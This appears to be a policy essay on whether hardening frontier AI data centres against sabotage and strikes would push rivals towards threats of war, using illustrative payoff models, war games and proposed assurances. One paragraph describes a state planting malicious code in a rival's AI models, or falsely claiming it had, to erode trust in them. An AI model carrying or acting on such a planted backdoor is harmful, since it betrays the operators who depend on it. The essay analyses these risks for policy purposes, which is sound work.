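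Iran rushed to protect Pickaxe Mountain in February 2026 while it was expecting an attack, according to The Jerusalem Post. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. The threat of war is a plausible cause, though Iran may also have been moving equipment from its damaged plants. Israeli intelligence believes Iran moved centrifuges and some enriched uranium to the site, according to Yeung (2026), in *What is Pickaxe Mountain, Iran’s secretive facility*. Iran says it is doing no nuclear work there, and inspectors have never been inside.

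Four days before the war began in February, a Pentagon office signed a $1.2 million emergency contract to repair an underground test site in New Mexico. *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (Ynet, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN the tests concerned Iran's deepest facilities. *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes* (Trevithick, 2026) adds that the same range helped prepare for the 2025 strikes. If the sources are right, the repair is a direct American response to Iranian digging, but a small one, since repairing a test site is a long way from having a working weapon.

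By late November 2026 the United States hadn't bombed the mountain, though Trump said it would "definitely" do so if it resumed large-scale attacks. Analysts had found another deep site under construction near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres away. One researcher quoted by Cook thinks it could be a missile base, but the analysts who found it say they can't rule out a nuclear purpose.

Discoveries like this can make a cycle look faster than it is. In 2005 the number of important buried sites known to American intelligence was rising by about 10% a year. The National Research Council attributed this mostly to analysts finding more sites, and only partly to other countries building new ones to escape American weapons.

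### What rock doesn't protect

People, air and electricity have to get into a bunker, however deep it is. One command centre the Council describes lies under at least 400 metres of rock but still has two horizontal entrances and a vertical shaft. An attacker that can't reach the underground halls can try to bury the entrances or cut the power, and the defender can prepare by adding exits and generators. Experts disagreed in 2005 about whether conventional attacks of this kind could disable a deep site.

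At Fordow, American planners aimed at two ventilation shafts. Iran had covered them with concrete shortly before the attack, and Caine said the first bombs removed the covers so that the next could go down the shafts. Iran had identified the weak point but couldn't protect it well enough in the time it had.

Staff are also exposed whenever they travel. In early March 2026, an attacker, presumably Israel, struck a vehicle outside Pickaxe Mountain, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in WHMI's *Iran's hidden mountain nuclear site raises urgent threat*.

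### Heat and power in a buried data centre

These weaknesses matter much more for an AI project. An enrichment plant the size of Fordow needs a few megawatts at most, while a frontier training campus needs hundreds or thousands, nearly all of which has to leave the mountain as heat.

If an attack destroyed all the outside cooling equipment of a buried 100-megawatt site, the operator could keep the chips running for a while by using stored water to absorb their heat. If the water warmed by 40°C, the site would use about 20 Olympic swimming pools of it a day. A one-gigawatt campus would need about 200, so storage could cover a short repair but not a long siege.

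Moving the power station underground would make cooling harder. A typical steam plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so for every 100 megawatts it supplied, the builder would have to remove about 200 megawatts of heat from the plant as well as 100 from the chips. The builder could leave the power station outside, but then an attacker could hit it.

Attacking the cooling or power would usually only interrupt the project, because the chips would survive and the operator could restart once engineers had replaced the pumps or transformers. If repairs took a month, a rival that wanted to keep the site shut for a year would have to attack about 12 times. Burial may therefore force a rival to conduct a long campaign rather than a single raid, and a campaign would be much harder to conduct without starting a major war.

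The earlier window model shows how this could change the form of an attack. Suppose the project would cause the rival a loss of 100, and interrupting it for a month would avert 10 of that. With an 80% chance of success, the attempt is worth 8, which is less than the cost of 30 assumed for an air strike but more than the 5 assumed for a covert operation. The rival would switch from bombing to sabotage.

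Burying a facility does little to stop sabotage. Stuxnet, for example, damaged centrifuges that were underground. A buried data centre also needs new chips every few years and regular software updates, so its builder would have to secure its suppliers and networks as carefully as its tunnels.

### How a spiral over AI projects might run, and stop

A builder might start by burying its most important chips. Its rival could respond with drones that target the cooling plants, and the builder could then add interceptors and spare plants. If any one of four plants could keep the essential work going, and an attack had an independent 80% chance of destroying each, the attack would stop that work only about 41% of the time. The rival might then look for something all four plants depended on, such as a river or their control software. If the rival got into the software, the builder would have to redesign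 the controls or run each plant on a different system.

The prospect of a better weapon makes a rival more willing to wait only if it expects the weapon to arrive in time. The GBU-28 took weeks from early work to delivery, but the GBU-57 took about seven years. A rival that expected a decisive AI system within two years couldn't rely on a programme that slow.

Cost could slow the spiral, since a higher *a* in Richardson's model makes the race level off sooner. If a buried campus costs several hundred billion dollars, few builders will pay for one, and fewer will pay again to go deeper. But rivals' costs of attacking may fall at the same time. Cheap drones can threaten transformers that cost millions of dollars and take a long time to replace.

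Digging deeper is also likely to stop helping at some point. Once the halls are out of reach of every available weapon, another 100 metres of rock adds no protection, because the cooling outlets and power lines are still at the surface. AI projects could reach this point sooner than nuclear plants do, since they depend so heavily on outside power and cooling. The competition might then continue in computer security and supply chains, where nobody can identify a sufficient level of protection. More efficient chips could also restart the digging by allowing a small, easily cooled site to do work that now needs a huge one.

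An agreement might stop the spiral before either side spent so much. The limit on South Korean warheads shows that governments can restrain such weapons for years, though that was an agreement between allies. One between the United States and China would be harder, partly because their weapons have other targets. Even if both promised to leave each other's data centres alone, the United States would still want bombs that could reach bunkers in Iran, North Korea and Russia, and China would have to consider those bombs when deciding how deep to dig.

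## When sabotage no longer works: the shift to threats of major war

Suppose a builder hardens its AI project so well that hackers can't enter it and missiles can't reach it. A rival can then accept the project or threaten something else the builder values, such as its fleet, power stations or cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put such threats at the top of their escalation ladder, to be used only if less drastic measures failed. Hardening removes those lesser options but leaves the threats, because a bunker around a data centre doesn't protect the rest of the country.

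Sabotage can stop a project without the builder's consent, but a threat of war works only if it persuades the builder to stop. Schelling called this kind of threat "compellence" and thought it was usually harder than deterrence, partly because the side that gives in has to do so visibly.

### What the rival does instead

Suppose again that a dangerous project would cost the rival 100, and that the rival believes with probability *q* that this project is dangerous. It has three ways of trying to stop it:

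| Option | Cost to the rival | Chance of success, exposed project | Chance of success, hardened project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Air or missile strike | 30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Threat of major war | 50 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The cost of 50 for a threat could represent a 5% chance of a war in which the rival would lose 1,000. Each option is worth 100*q* times its chance of success, minus its cost.

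Against an exposed project, sabotage is worth 60*q* − 2 to a rival, which is more than either alternative at any value of *q*. If the rival were certain of the danger, it would value sabotage at 58, a strike at 50 and a threat of war at 20. Sabotage has so little downside that it is worthwhile whenever *q* is above about 0.03, so the rival would interfere with many harmless projects.

Once the project is hardened, sabotage is worth only 10*q* − 2 to the rival, and a strike isn't worthwhile even if the danger is certain. Threatening war is still worth 70*q* − 50. If *q* is below 0.2, the rival leaves the project alone. Between 0.2 and 0.8, it tries sabotage, which will probably fail. Above 0.8, its best option is to threaten war.

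Hardening therefore calms a rival with moderate fears but makes one with extreme fears more dangerous. At *q* = 0.5, the rival still chooses sabotage, but the sabotage, which used to work most of the time, now usually fails. At *q* = 0.9, the rival switches from quiet sabotage to a threat that carries a 5% risk of a major war. The calmer outcome still leaves the rival worse off, because a project that really is dangerous now has a 90% chance of surviving the sabotage.

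Hardening can also change *q*. In the earlier signalling example, a rival's belief rose from 0.3 to 0.53 when it saw a bunker, and to 0.77 when inspectors were refused entry. That rival would still narrowly prefer to rely on weak sabotage.

The threshold of 0.8 is sensitive to the other numbers. If the rival expected to lose 200 instead of 100, it would threaten war against a hardened project whenever *q* was above 0.4. A rival that expected to lose 100 would never threaten war if the threat had less than a 0.58 chance of success. If the expected loss is above 140, a rival that is certain of the danger would bomb even an exposed project rather than sabotage it, because a strike is more likely to succeed.

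The rival may also have options between sabotage and war. In his review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars. Suppose economic pressure had a 0.3 chance of stopping the hardened project, at a cost of 10. The rival would then prefer economic pressure to weak sabotage if *q* were above 0.4, and would never do better by threatening war. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so it could apply some of this pressure. But a builder that expected to dominate the world economy within a few years might be willing to endure a trade war until then.

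### Protection against hackers and protection against missiles

A builder may block one kind of attack and not the other. With the same numbers, the rival's best option would be:

| What the builder protects against | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Sabotage | Sabotage | Sabotage |
| Missiles only | Sabotage | Sabotage | Sabotage |
| Sabotage only | Weak sabotage | Strike | Strike |
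| Both | Weak sabotage | Weak sabotage | Threat of war |

A bunker with poor computer security makes no difference here, because the rival wasn't going to bomb the project anyway. Good computer security at an exposed site is much more provocative, because it pushes the rival towards a strike once *q* is above 0.4. A builder is quite likely to pass through this stage, since it can improve its networks in months while a bunker takes years.

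Delaney reaches a similar conclusion. He advises anyone who wants MAIM to work not to pursue security level 5, the standard meant to keep out the most capable states. Cyberattacks would then remain effective, and rivals would be less likely to escalate to missiles. The advice is logical but uncomfortable, because a network that Chinese intelligence can enter may also be open to others who want to steal from it.

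Computer security also keeps out spies. A rival with *q* at 0.6 that could read the project's files might discover that the project was harmless and leave it alone. A rival that can't read them has to act on its suspicion. A bunker doesn't block this kind of spying, since an intruder can read files on a computer under 100 metres of rock if the computer is connected to an outside network.

Theft is another alternative to violence. A commenter defending MAIM below Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a model's weights also "maims" a project, because it narrows the gap between the two countries. The thief reduces its expected loss without damaging anything. Good security removes this option too, so a leading country that secures its models may give its rival more reason to consider force.

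These results depend on a strike carrying a fairly small penalty for the rival. If the penalty for bombing a nuclear power's territory were 60 instead of 30, the rival would never prefer a strike. Computer security alone would then have the same effect as protection against both cyberattacks and strikes: the rival would use weak sabotage at moderate values of *q* and threaten war above 0.8.

### Would the builder believe a threat of war?

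The assumed 0.7 chance that a threat succeeds is the most doubtful number in the example. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioned even MAIM's narrower threat to attack AI projects. In Mazarr's later summary, their reasons included the large number of targets and the lack of intelligence good enough to justify starting a war.

Doubt about intelligence is a more serious problem for a threat of major war than for sabotage. A government that sabotages a harmless project wastes a little money and perhaps embarrasses itself, but going to war over one would be a catastrophic mistake. The builder knows this and may expect the rival to hesitate.

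The doubt about targets matters less here, because a rival that threatens the builder's cities doesn't need to find the data centres. But it would be threatening a nuclear-armed country with destruction and inviting the same in return.

Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack altogether. If he is right, a country with a hardened project only has to hold out until its system works. Its rival would need to issue an ultimatum well before then, when it has less evidence that the project is dangerous. Effective sabotage would have given the rival more time to find out whether it is.

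A builder can also advance in steps too small to justify a war. Delaney gives the example of adding chips and enlarging training runs slowly enough that no single change prompts China to intervene. A rival can respond to a small step with limited sabotage, but it can't scale down a major war in the same way. The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests drawing a clearer line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. Even that could happen gradually, as people do less of the work each month.

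Some ambiguous threats still deter, however. Delaney points out that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia is more cautious than it would be if NATO countries never fired.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the project went ahead and 1,000 in a war. A threat to start a war outright to stop the project wouldn't be believable. The rival could more plausibly raise the risk of war, for instance by putting its nuclear forces on alert, and wait for the builder to give way. It would accept up to a 10% chance of war to avoid losing 100. If the builder would also lose 1,000 in a war and expected to gain 50 from the project, the builder would accept only a 5% chance and should give way first. If the builder expected to gain 200, it would accept up to 20%, and the rival should give way first. Neither side can be sure how much the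 project is worth to the other, so both may hold out too long.

An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a more extreme case, in which leaders think losing their sovereignty would be worse than war, so the prospect of mutual destruction no longer deters them. In this example, their expected loss would be above 1,000, and a rival might then be willing to actually carry out its threat. Fearon's argument that superintelligence would not end nuclear deterrence suggests this case is less likely, because a country that can still retaliate has much less reason to fear losing its sovereignty.

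China's record makes its threats less believable. Delaney notes that it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing, and that the United States might think it was bluffing again. He suggests that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. Hardening makes this approach less likely to work, because if the early attacks fail, American leaders may not notice them or may conclude that China can't do much. China would then have to convince them it was serious with words or with a much more dangerous act.

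The threat would be more believable if a war had already begun for other reasons. Delaney observes that attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for MAIM, assuming the United States is the country building superintelligence. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, with the Communist Party out of office or China no longer a great power. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that these dynamics slow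 AI development by at least six months.

By his own definitions, 25% is too low an estimate of the chance of a six-month delay. The second step already includes the delay, so the chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, whatever the United States does next. The 25% is the chance that China causes the delay and the United States then backs down. The remaining 17% is the chance that the United States carries on despite the delay, which is the outcome most likely to end in a major war.

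Delaney treats the steps as largely independent but recognizes that they affect one another. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation, and the United States may not race at all if it expects to be the side that backs down. His numbers also cover everything from hacking to nuclear attack, so they don't measure how often a threat of war would work.

Hardening would probably reduce both 60% figures, because attacks would do less damage and the United States would have less reason to give in. If it cut each to 30%, the chance that China causes a long delay and the United States backs down would fall from 25% to about 6%, while the chance that China causes one and the United States carries on would fall only from 17% to 15%. On these assumptions, hardening prevents many more settlements than confrontations.

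One reason Delaney gives that the United States might not back down is that it could keep working in buried data centres or across many scattered sites. But he also gives several reasons to doubt that it could. Computing is still very centralized, and protecting it would take so much time and money that China might catch up.

China might also plant malicious code in American models, or claim that it had. American commanders might then be unwilling to trust those models with military tasks, even if nobody could find anything wrong with them. A false claim would take China very little effort, so it could be an attractive alternative to threatening war. It would be most convincing if American networks had been insecure at some point during the models' training.

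The most drastic option on Delaney's list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics and the power grid across a wide area. He thinks the United States probably couldn't intercept all the weapons, and the damage could set AI development back by years. Deep rock would shield a buried data centre from much of the pulse, but not the factories, power lines and suppliers it depends on. The attack would also cut off electricity to hospitals and water systems, so a threat to carry it out would amount to a threat of nuclear war.

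American politics could favour either outcome. Delaney thinks the public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world with AI. But leaders might see backing down as weakness. He suggests that they could present a slowdown as a response to their own safety concerns, and that China might make this easier by limiting its own projects too. A president who had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a bunker would find it harder to give that explanation.

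### What CNAS proposed and what the press reported

American analysts have also discussed the reverse case, in which China is about to reach AGI first. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how AGI could affect the rivalry between the United States and China. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a national security official in the Obama administration.

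Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, rather than predicting when it will arrive. He considers the choices each government would face when both are pursuing it, when one is close, when only one has it and when both do. He argues that AGI wouldn't automatically make either country dominant, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power. He describes AGI as a rising priority in Beijing but not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley.

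He recommends that the government run an exercise to explore at what point, and how, it might try to keep China from reaching AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. He wants diplomatic channels with China on AI, which the two countries' leaders had discussed in Beijing that May.

Press coverage focused on bombing. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) describes the proposed exercise as readiness drills for measures up to and including strikes on Chinese data centres. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in an OECD incident database, presents what was a discussion of strikes as a proposal. But Stokes wrote that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable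 de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.

At an online event on 3 September, he went somewhat further than the recommendation, saying that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. The South China Morning Post reported his remarks, and Chinese Press, a Chinese-language news site, relayed its account. Planning an exercise and gathering evidence both fall far short of deciding to attack, but that might not reassure a Chinese official.

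The same account quotes William Hartung, an American arms analyst, who called attacking data centres over how China might use them in future extremely reckless and warned of a war between two nuclear powers. *Chinese Press* complained that openly discussing strikes on data centres would poison the atmosphere. If Chinese leaders agree, they have a reason to harden their projects whether or not they are planning a breakout.

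Stokes also considers milder measures. Wilkins quotes him as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". That fits the example, in which covert sabotage has only minor consequences for the attacker, but American policy gives some reason for doubt. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the first Trump administration's statement of nuclear policy, left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Having reserved that right for itself, the United States can't be very confident that China would treat a major cyberattack as a minor matter.

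Wilkins also highlights the line "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." This is true of nearly all of them today, but not of one in a deep enough bunker. An American president facing such a data center would have to choose among much worse options. The exercise Stokes recommends would be more useful if it included that case.

### War games and formal models

Games give some idea of how people reason under this kind of pressure. RAND ran its *Two Moonshots* exercise six times. Predd and colleagues report that players, led by a simulated national security adviser, had to recommend a course of action to the president. They first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government help after passing a threshold it said amounted to AGI.

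Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up American work. Those who worried most about the dangers of AI itself were more willing to give up some of America's advantage in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players' beliefs about the advantage of being first influenced how seriously they considered options that could undermine stability between the two countries. This is some evidence for the role of beliefs about *q* and *L* in the example.

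The players, however, weren't sure whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were realistic, and they wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. This uncertainty is hard to reconcile with a model in which a rival is 90% sure of the danger and threatens war.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, has teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), teams playing governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI, and the game's developers say this concern has grown over time. The game shows that players think of this option without much prompting, but people take risks in a game that they might not take in office.

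*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses mathematical models instead of players. The first is a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both economies grow fastest if the countries cooperate, but each country does better by choosing sabotage whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds repeated rounds, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable.

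A simple example with invented numbers shows how hardening could help. Suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other. A country that sabotages the other gains 2 but loses 0.5 in carrying out the attack, and the victim loses 3. Each country gains a net 1.5 by sabotaging, so both do it and each ends up with 1.5 instead of 3. If both harden and sabotage becomes a fifth as effective, the saboteur gains only 0.4, which is less than the 0.5 it loses, so neither attacks and each gets 3.

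This is the best case for hardening, but it leaves out the additions that make Root's later models less stable. A country that expected its rival to build a wonder weapon would still want to stop it, and if sabotage no longer worked, only more dangerous options would remain.

Root's final model includes shared risks such as misuse and loss of control, which could give both countries a reason to cooperate. That brings him closer to *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), which argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Which of these results applies depends on how much each government thinks it would gain by winning and lose in a disaster, and game theory doesn't settle that.

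RAND's published accounts of *Two Moonshots* and of Root's models don't mention any variation in hardening, and neither does Axios's account of Intelligence Rising, so they provide no direct evidence that protected projects lead to threats of war. A better test would be to give some groups a scenario with exposed data centres and others the same scenario with buried ones, then compare how often each group threatened war.

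Such a test would need many sessions. If 10% of groups threatened war over exposed data centres and 40% did so over buried ones, researchers would need about 32 groups for each version, or 64 sessions in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. RAND's Girven reports that the series that includes *Two Moonshots* had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios.

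## Limits and assurances that could make protection less provocative

A government that wants to protect its AI project without pushing a rival towards war could protect it only partly, time the protection carefully, or combine it with promises and inspections. Analysts have proposed versions of most of these. Each addresses some of the dangers described so far, but a few could make others worse.

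### Agreeing not to fortify

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to reach an understanding that nobody will fortify AI projects. If nobody builds bunkers, rivals don't have to attack before one is finished or develop a more powerful weapon to destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja have a looser aim, which is to avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. That leaves room for guards, fences and backup generators. Governments would have to agree on which protections to allow, preferably with a limit they could verify by satellite. They could check a limit on interceptors far more easily than a limit on computer security.

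The attacks of 2026 have made such an understanding harder to accept. Data centres in the Gulf need protection from Iran, whatever Washington and Beijing promise each other. One answer would be to cap air defences, as the ABM Treaty capped missile defences, rather than ban them. Suppose each campus could have 50 interceptors, each able to stop one drone or missile. A raid by 20 Iranian drones would fail, while China could still get through with 100 missiles. But China would need a much larger attack than it would against an undefended site, and a larger attack is more likely to start a war. An army could also break the cap in a crisis, when it matters most, by driving extra batteries to the campus.

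An agreement would also change what a rival could infer from a bunker. In the earlier signalling example, the rival initially put the chance of a breakout bid at 30%. Suppose that, under a ban, 40% of breakout bids and only 5% of harmless projects still hardened. Out of 100 projects, 12 breakout bids and three or four harmless ones would break the ban, so a rival that saw a bunker would put the chance of a breakout bid at about 77%. False alarms would be rarer, but a harmless builder that broke the ban because it feared a third country would be in serious danger.

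A formal treaty looks unlikely for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a more modest idea from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, "parallel" discussions and actions by the two countries. The article is about AI safety, but each government could also announce its own limit on fortification and watch whether the other did the same, though either could abandon its limit just as easily.

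### Security against terrorists but not against major powers

Hendrycks has suggested concentrating on security that would stop terrorists rather than a superpower. On RAND's five-level scale for the security of AI models, level 3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 those states' top-priority operations. Hendrycks considers level 5 daunting to reach and less important than level 3 or 4. A government could probably still get into a project at level 4, but only with an effort it would save for something it really feared.

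That could make a rival more selective. In the earlier example, covert sabotage cost the rival 2 and had a 0.6 chance of success, while a missile strike cost 30 and had a 0.8 chance. The table shows what happens at a site with no bunker if better security makes sabotage more expensive, less likely to succeed, or both.

| Computer security | Cost of sabotage | Chance of success | Sabotage is worthwhile if *q* is above | A strike is better if *q* is above |
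|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2 | 0.6 | 0.03 | never |
| Makes sabotage expensive | 10 | 0.6 | 0.17 | never |
| Also makes it less reliable | 10 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| Nearly always stops it | 10 | 0.1 | never | 0.38 |

Hendrycks needs the case in the second row, where the rival leaves alone projects that it thinks are probably harmless and never does better by using missiles. But a modest loss of reliability is enough to make missiles attractive to a rival that is fairly sure a project is dangerous, and no security engineer can control the loss that precisely.

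As criminals get better tools, developers have to improve their security just to keep them out, and the same improvements obstruct foreign intelligence services. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that existing models can already mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

Strong security makes it harder for criminals to steal a dangerous model, but it also takes away a rival's quietest way to stop one. In his IAPS review, Delaney advises supporters of MAIM not to pursue security level 5. This accepts a higher risk of theft so that rivals can still sabotage one another's projects quietly and see into them. Mazarr wants the reverse, "a radically higher degree of cybersecurity" across society, because he expects the main dangers to be an accumulation of attacks and accidents involving AI, not one country's sudden dominance. If he is right, rivals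 have little reason to bomb a well-secured project, but if he is wrong, his advice could leave a frightened government with no way to stop one except missiles.

Developers might remove part of the conflict by treating theft and interruption differently. Theft is harder to reverse than a cut power line, which an operator can repair, because nobody can recall a stolen model, and a copy held by a Chinese intelligence agency might be stolen again by someone worse. A developer could therefore guard its weights very strictly and leave its power supply exposed. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes covertly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a site's grid connection. A terrorist who did the same would cause an expensive outage but would not obtain a weapon. However, guarding the weights this strictly would also stop the rival from monitoring the project,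 because spying requires much the same access as theft.

If the weights were well guarded, China would also lose the chance to keep up by stealing them. Delaney notes that a country able to keep copying its rival's models might never fall far enough behind to need to attack. He adds that China might lack the chips to compete even with the same models. American policy is making that more likely. In November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A country with a stolen model and a tenth of its rival's chips can run only about a tenth as many copies. Leaving the weights poorly guarded may therefore reassure China less than supporters of MAIM hope.

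### Starting early

In an IAPS review, Delaney advises people who would rather see the United States race ahead than accept MAIM to harden data centres pre-emptively and invest in distributed training, which spreads a single training run over many sites. Doing this before rivals become suspicious is meant to keep them from misreading the protection or seeing a closing window to attack.

The earlier window model gives a rough idea of how early construction must start. A rival attacks a half-built bunker if *q*, its belief that the project is dangerous, is above 0.375. Suppose *q* rises by 0.1 a year and an attack stays equally likely to succeed until the bunker is finished. A bunker that takes three years to build is then safe only if work starts before *q* reaches 0.075. If work starts when *q* is 0.3, *q* passes the threshold after nine months, with more than two years left. Air defences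 and spare cooling plants that take six months to build could wait until *q* was about 0.32.

It may already be too late for the three-year bunker. The Trump administration now prefers to call AI "super intelligence", which is unlikely to calm Chinese leaders, though it is poor evidence of what they believe. The owner of a bunker built early would also soon have to enlarge it, while rivals were watching more anxiously. Distributed training avoids this problem because a developer can add ordinary sites one at a time, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell what the network was doing.

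### Hardening together

If two countries build their bunkers at the same time, each has an unfinished site that the other can hit in retaliation, which makes an early attack less attractive. Suppose, as before, that *q* is 0.5 and that attacking a half-built bunker is worth 40 − 30 = 10 to the rival. Suppose also that the rival's own unfinished project is worth 40 to it, and that the builder would answer an attack by striking that project with a 0.8 chance of success. Retaliation then adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 40 = 32, which lowers the value of the attack to −22, so the rival waits.

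The arrangement depends on the two projects being similarly valuable, because a country far behind has too little to lose. If the rival's project is worth only 4, retaliation against it adds 3.2 to the rival's losses, and the rival still gains 6.8 by attacking. The two would also have to finish at about the same time, because the one that finished first could attack the other's site without risking its own. This would be difficult, since democracies, companies and one-party states rarely build on the same schedule.

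A rival that is sure of the danger attacks even in the equal case, because its payoff is still positive (80 − 62 = 18). Building together therefore mainly prevents attacks based on suspicion.

### Notice and inspection

Before it starts digging, a builder could tell its rivals what the site is for, how deep it will be and how many chips it will hold, and then let inspectors check. This directly addresses the risk that rivals will misread the construction. It also gives a rival that expects to lose its chance to attack a reason to wait.

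*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)* offers a possible method. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and verify how their owners use them. The purpose is to halt dangerous AI research everywhere, but the same checks could also help make bunkers acceptable. Inspectors who counted the chips going into a mountain would learn a good deal about the site's capacity without seeing anyone's algorithms. The draft warns that new capabilities or development methods could weaken the scheme. For example, a low chip count would no longer be reassuring if developers learned to do dangerous work with a few thousand chips.

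The builder could also pause construction for an inspection. Suppose it stops when an attack's chance of success has fallen from 0.8 to 0.55. At *q* = 0.5, attacking before the work begins is worth 10 to the rival. Waiting is worth 12.5 if the inspection is certain to establish the project's purpose, and nothing if it establishes nothing, because an attack on suspicion alone would then be a mistake. The rival therefore waits if it thinks the inspection has more than an 80% chance of establishing the purpose, which would be hard to achieve when inspecting software. If the builder paused earlier, at 0.7, a one-in-three chance would be enough to make the rival wait, but it would attack before work resumed if the inspectors learned nothing.

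Governments would also worry that inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. A buried AI laboratory would be among the most sensitive sites in China or the United States. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities will be difficult in the near term, and suggests that the two countries cooperate in less sensitive areas.

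The order of verification and hardening also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja think states won't rush to accept verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. If they are right, a builder should admit inspectors before it hardens, because it has less to gain from inspection once it is safe from sabotage. Delaney takes no side on MAIM here but recommends research on verification either way.

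### A promise not to attack

Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States would promise, as official doctrine, not to attack Chinese AI projects, and China would promise the same in return. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that China did not conclude it was about to be subjugated. If the builders of AI projects believed these promises, fewer of them would feel they needed bunkers, and rivals would have less reason to develop weapons against bunkers.

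The promise is much less effective when the rival's chance to attack is running out. To prevent an attack on a half-built bunker in the model, the embarrassment of breaking the promise would have to lower the rival's payoff by at least 10 at *q* = 0.5, and by at least 42 at *q* = 0.9. Few governments that feared for their survival would care that much about embarrassment.

Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and treats promises as a base for other measures. China's poor record of complying with the 2015 cybersecurity agreement supports his caution, though CNAS (2026), which cites that record, still favours diplomacy. American behaviour could be just as discouraging. If the US government followed the advice in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* and rehearsed stopping a Chinese AGI project while preparing to steal its results,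 it would have trouble persuading Beijing that it had renounced attacks.

Resilience is meant to protect a country if another breaks its promises, but it can also suggest that the country doesn't trust those promises. A Chinese official could ask why the United States was burying its data centres if it believed what China had promised. The United States could reasonably answer that nobody should rely on promises alone, but that answer wouldn't convey much trust.

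The plan's larger gap is that a promise not to bomb Chinese data centres doesn't address China's main fear, which is what a finished American system might do. Delaney's IAPS review considers an assurance that would address this fear by binding the United States even after it had won the AI race. The United States could write into the rules governing its models that they must not help it overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to create a new AI without the same safeguard. Delaney expects the United States to be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that Russia, for one, would be reassured by any American promise. China would also need some way to check that the rule was in the model actually in use, and hadn't later been trained out at a site closed to inspectors.

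### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to start official AI talks, the first under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Before the talks, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both sides to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. Slower development would give a worried rival more time to find out what a project was for.

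During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The governments do not mention burying data centres, inspecting them or refraining from attacking them in either quoted passage.

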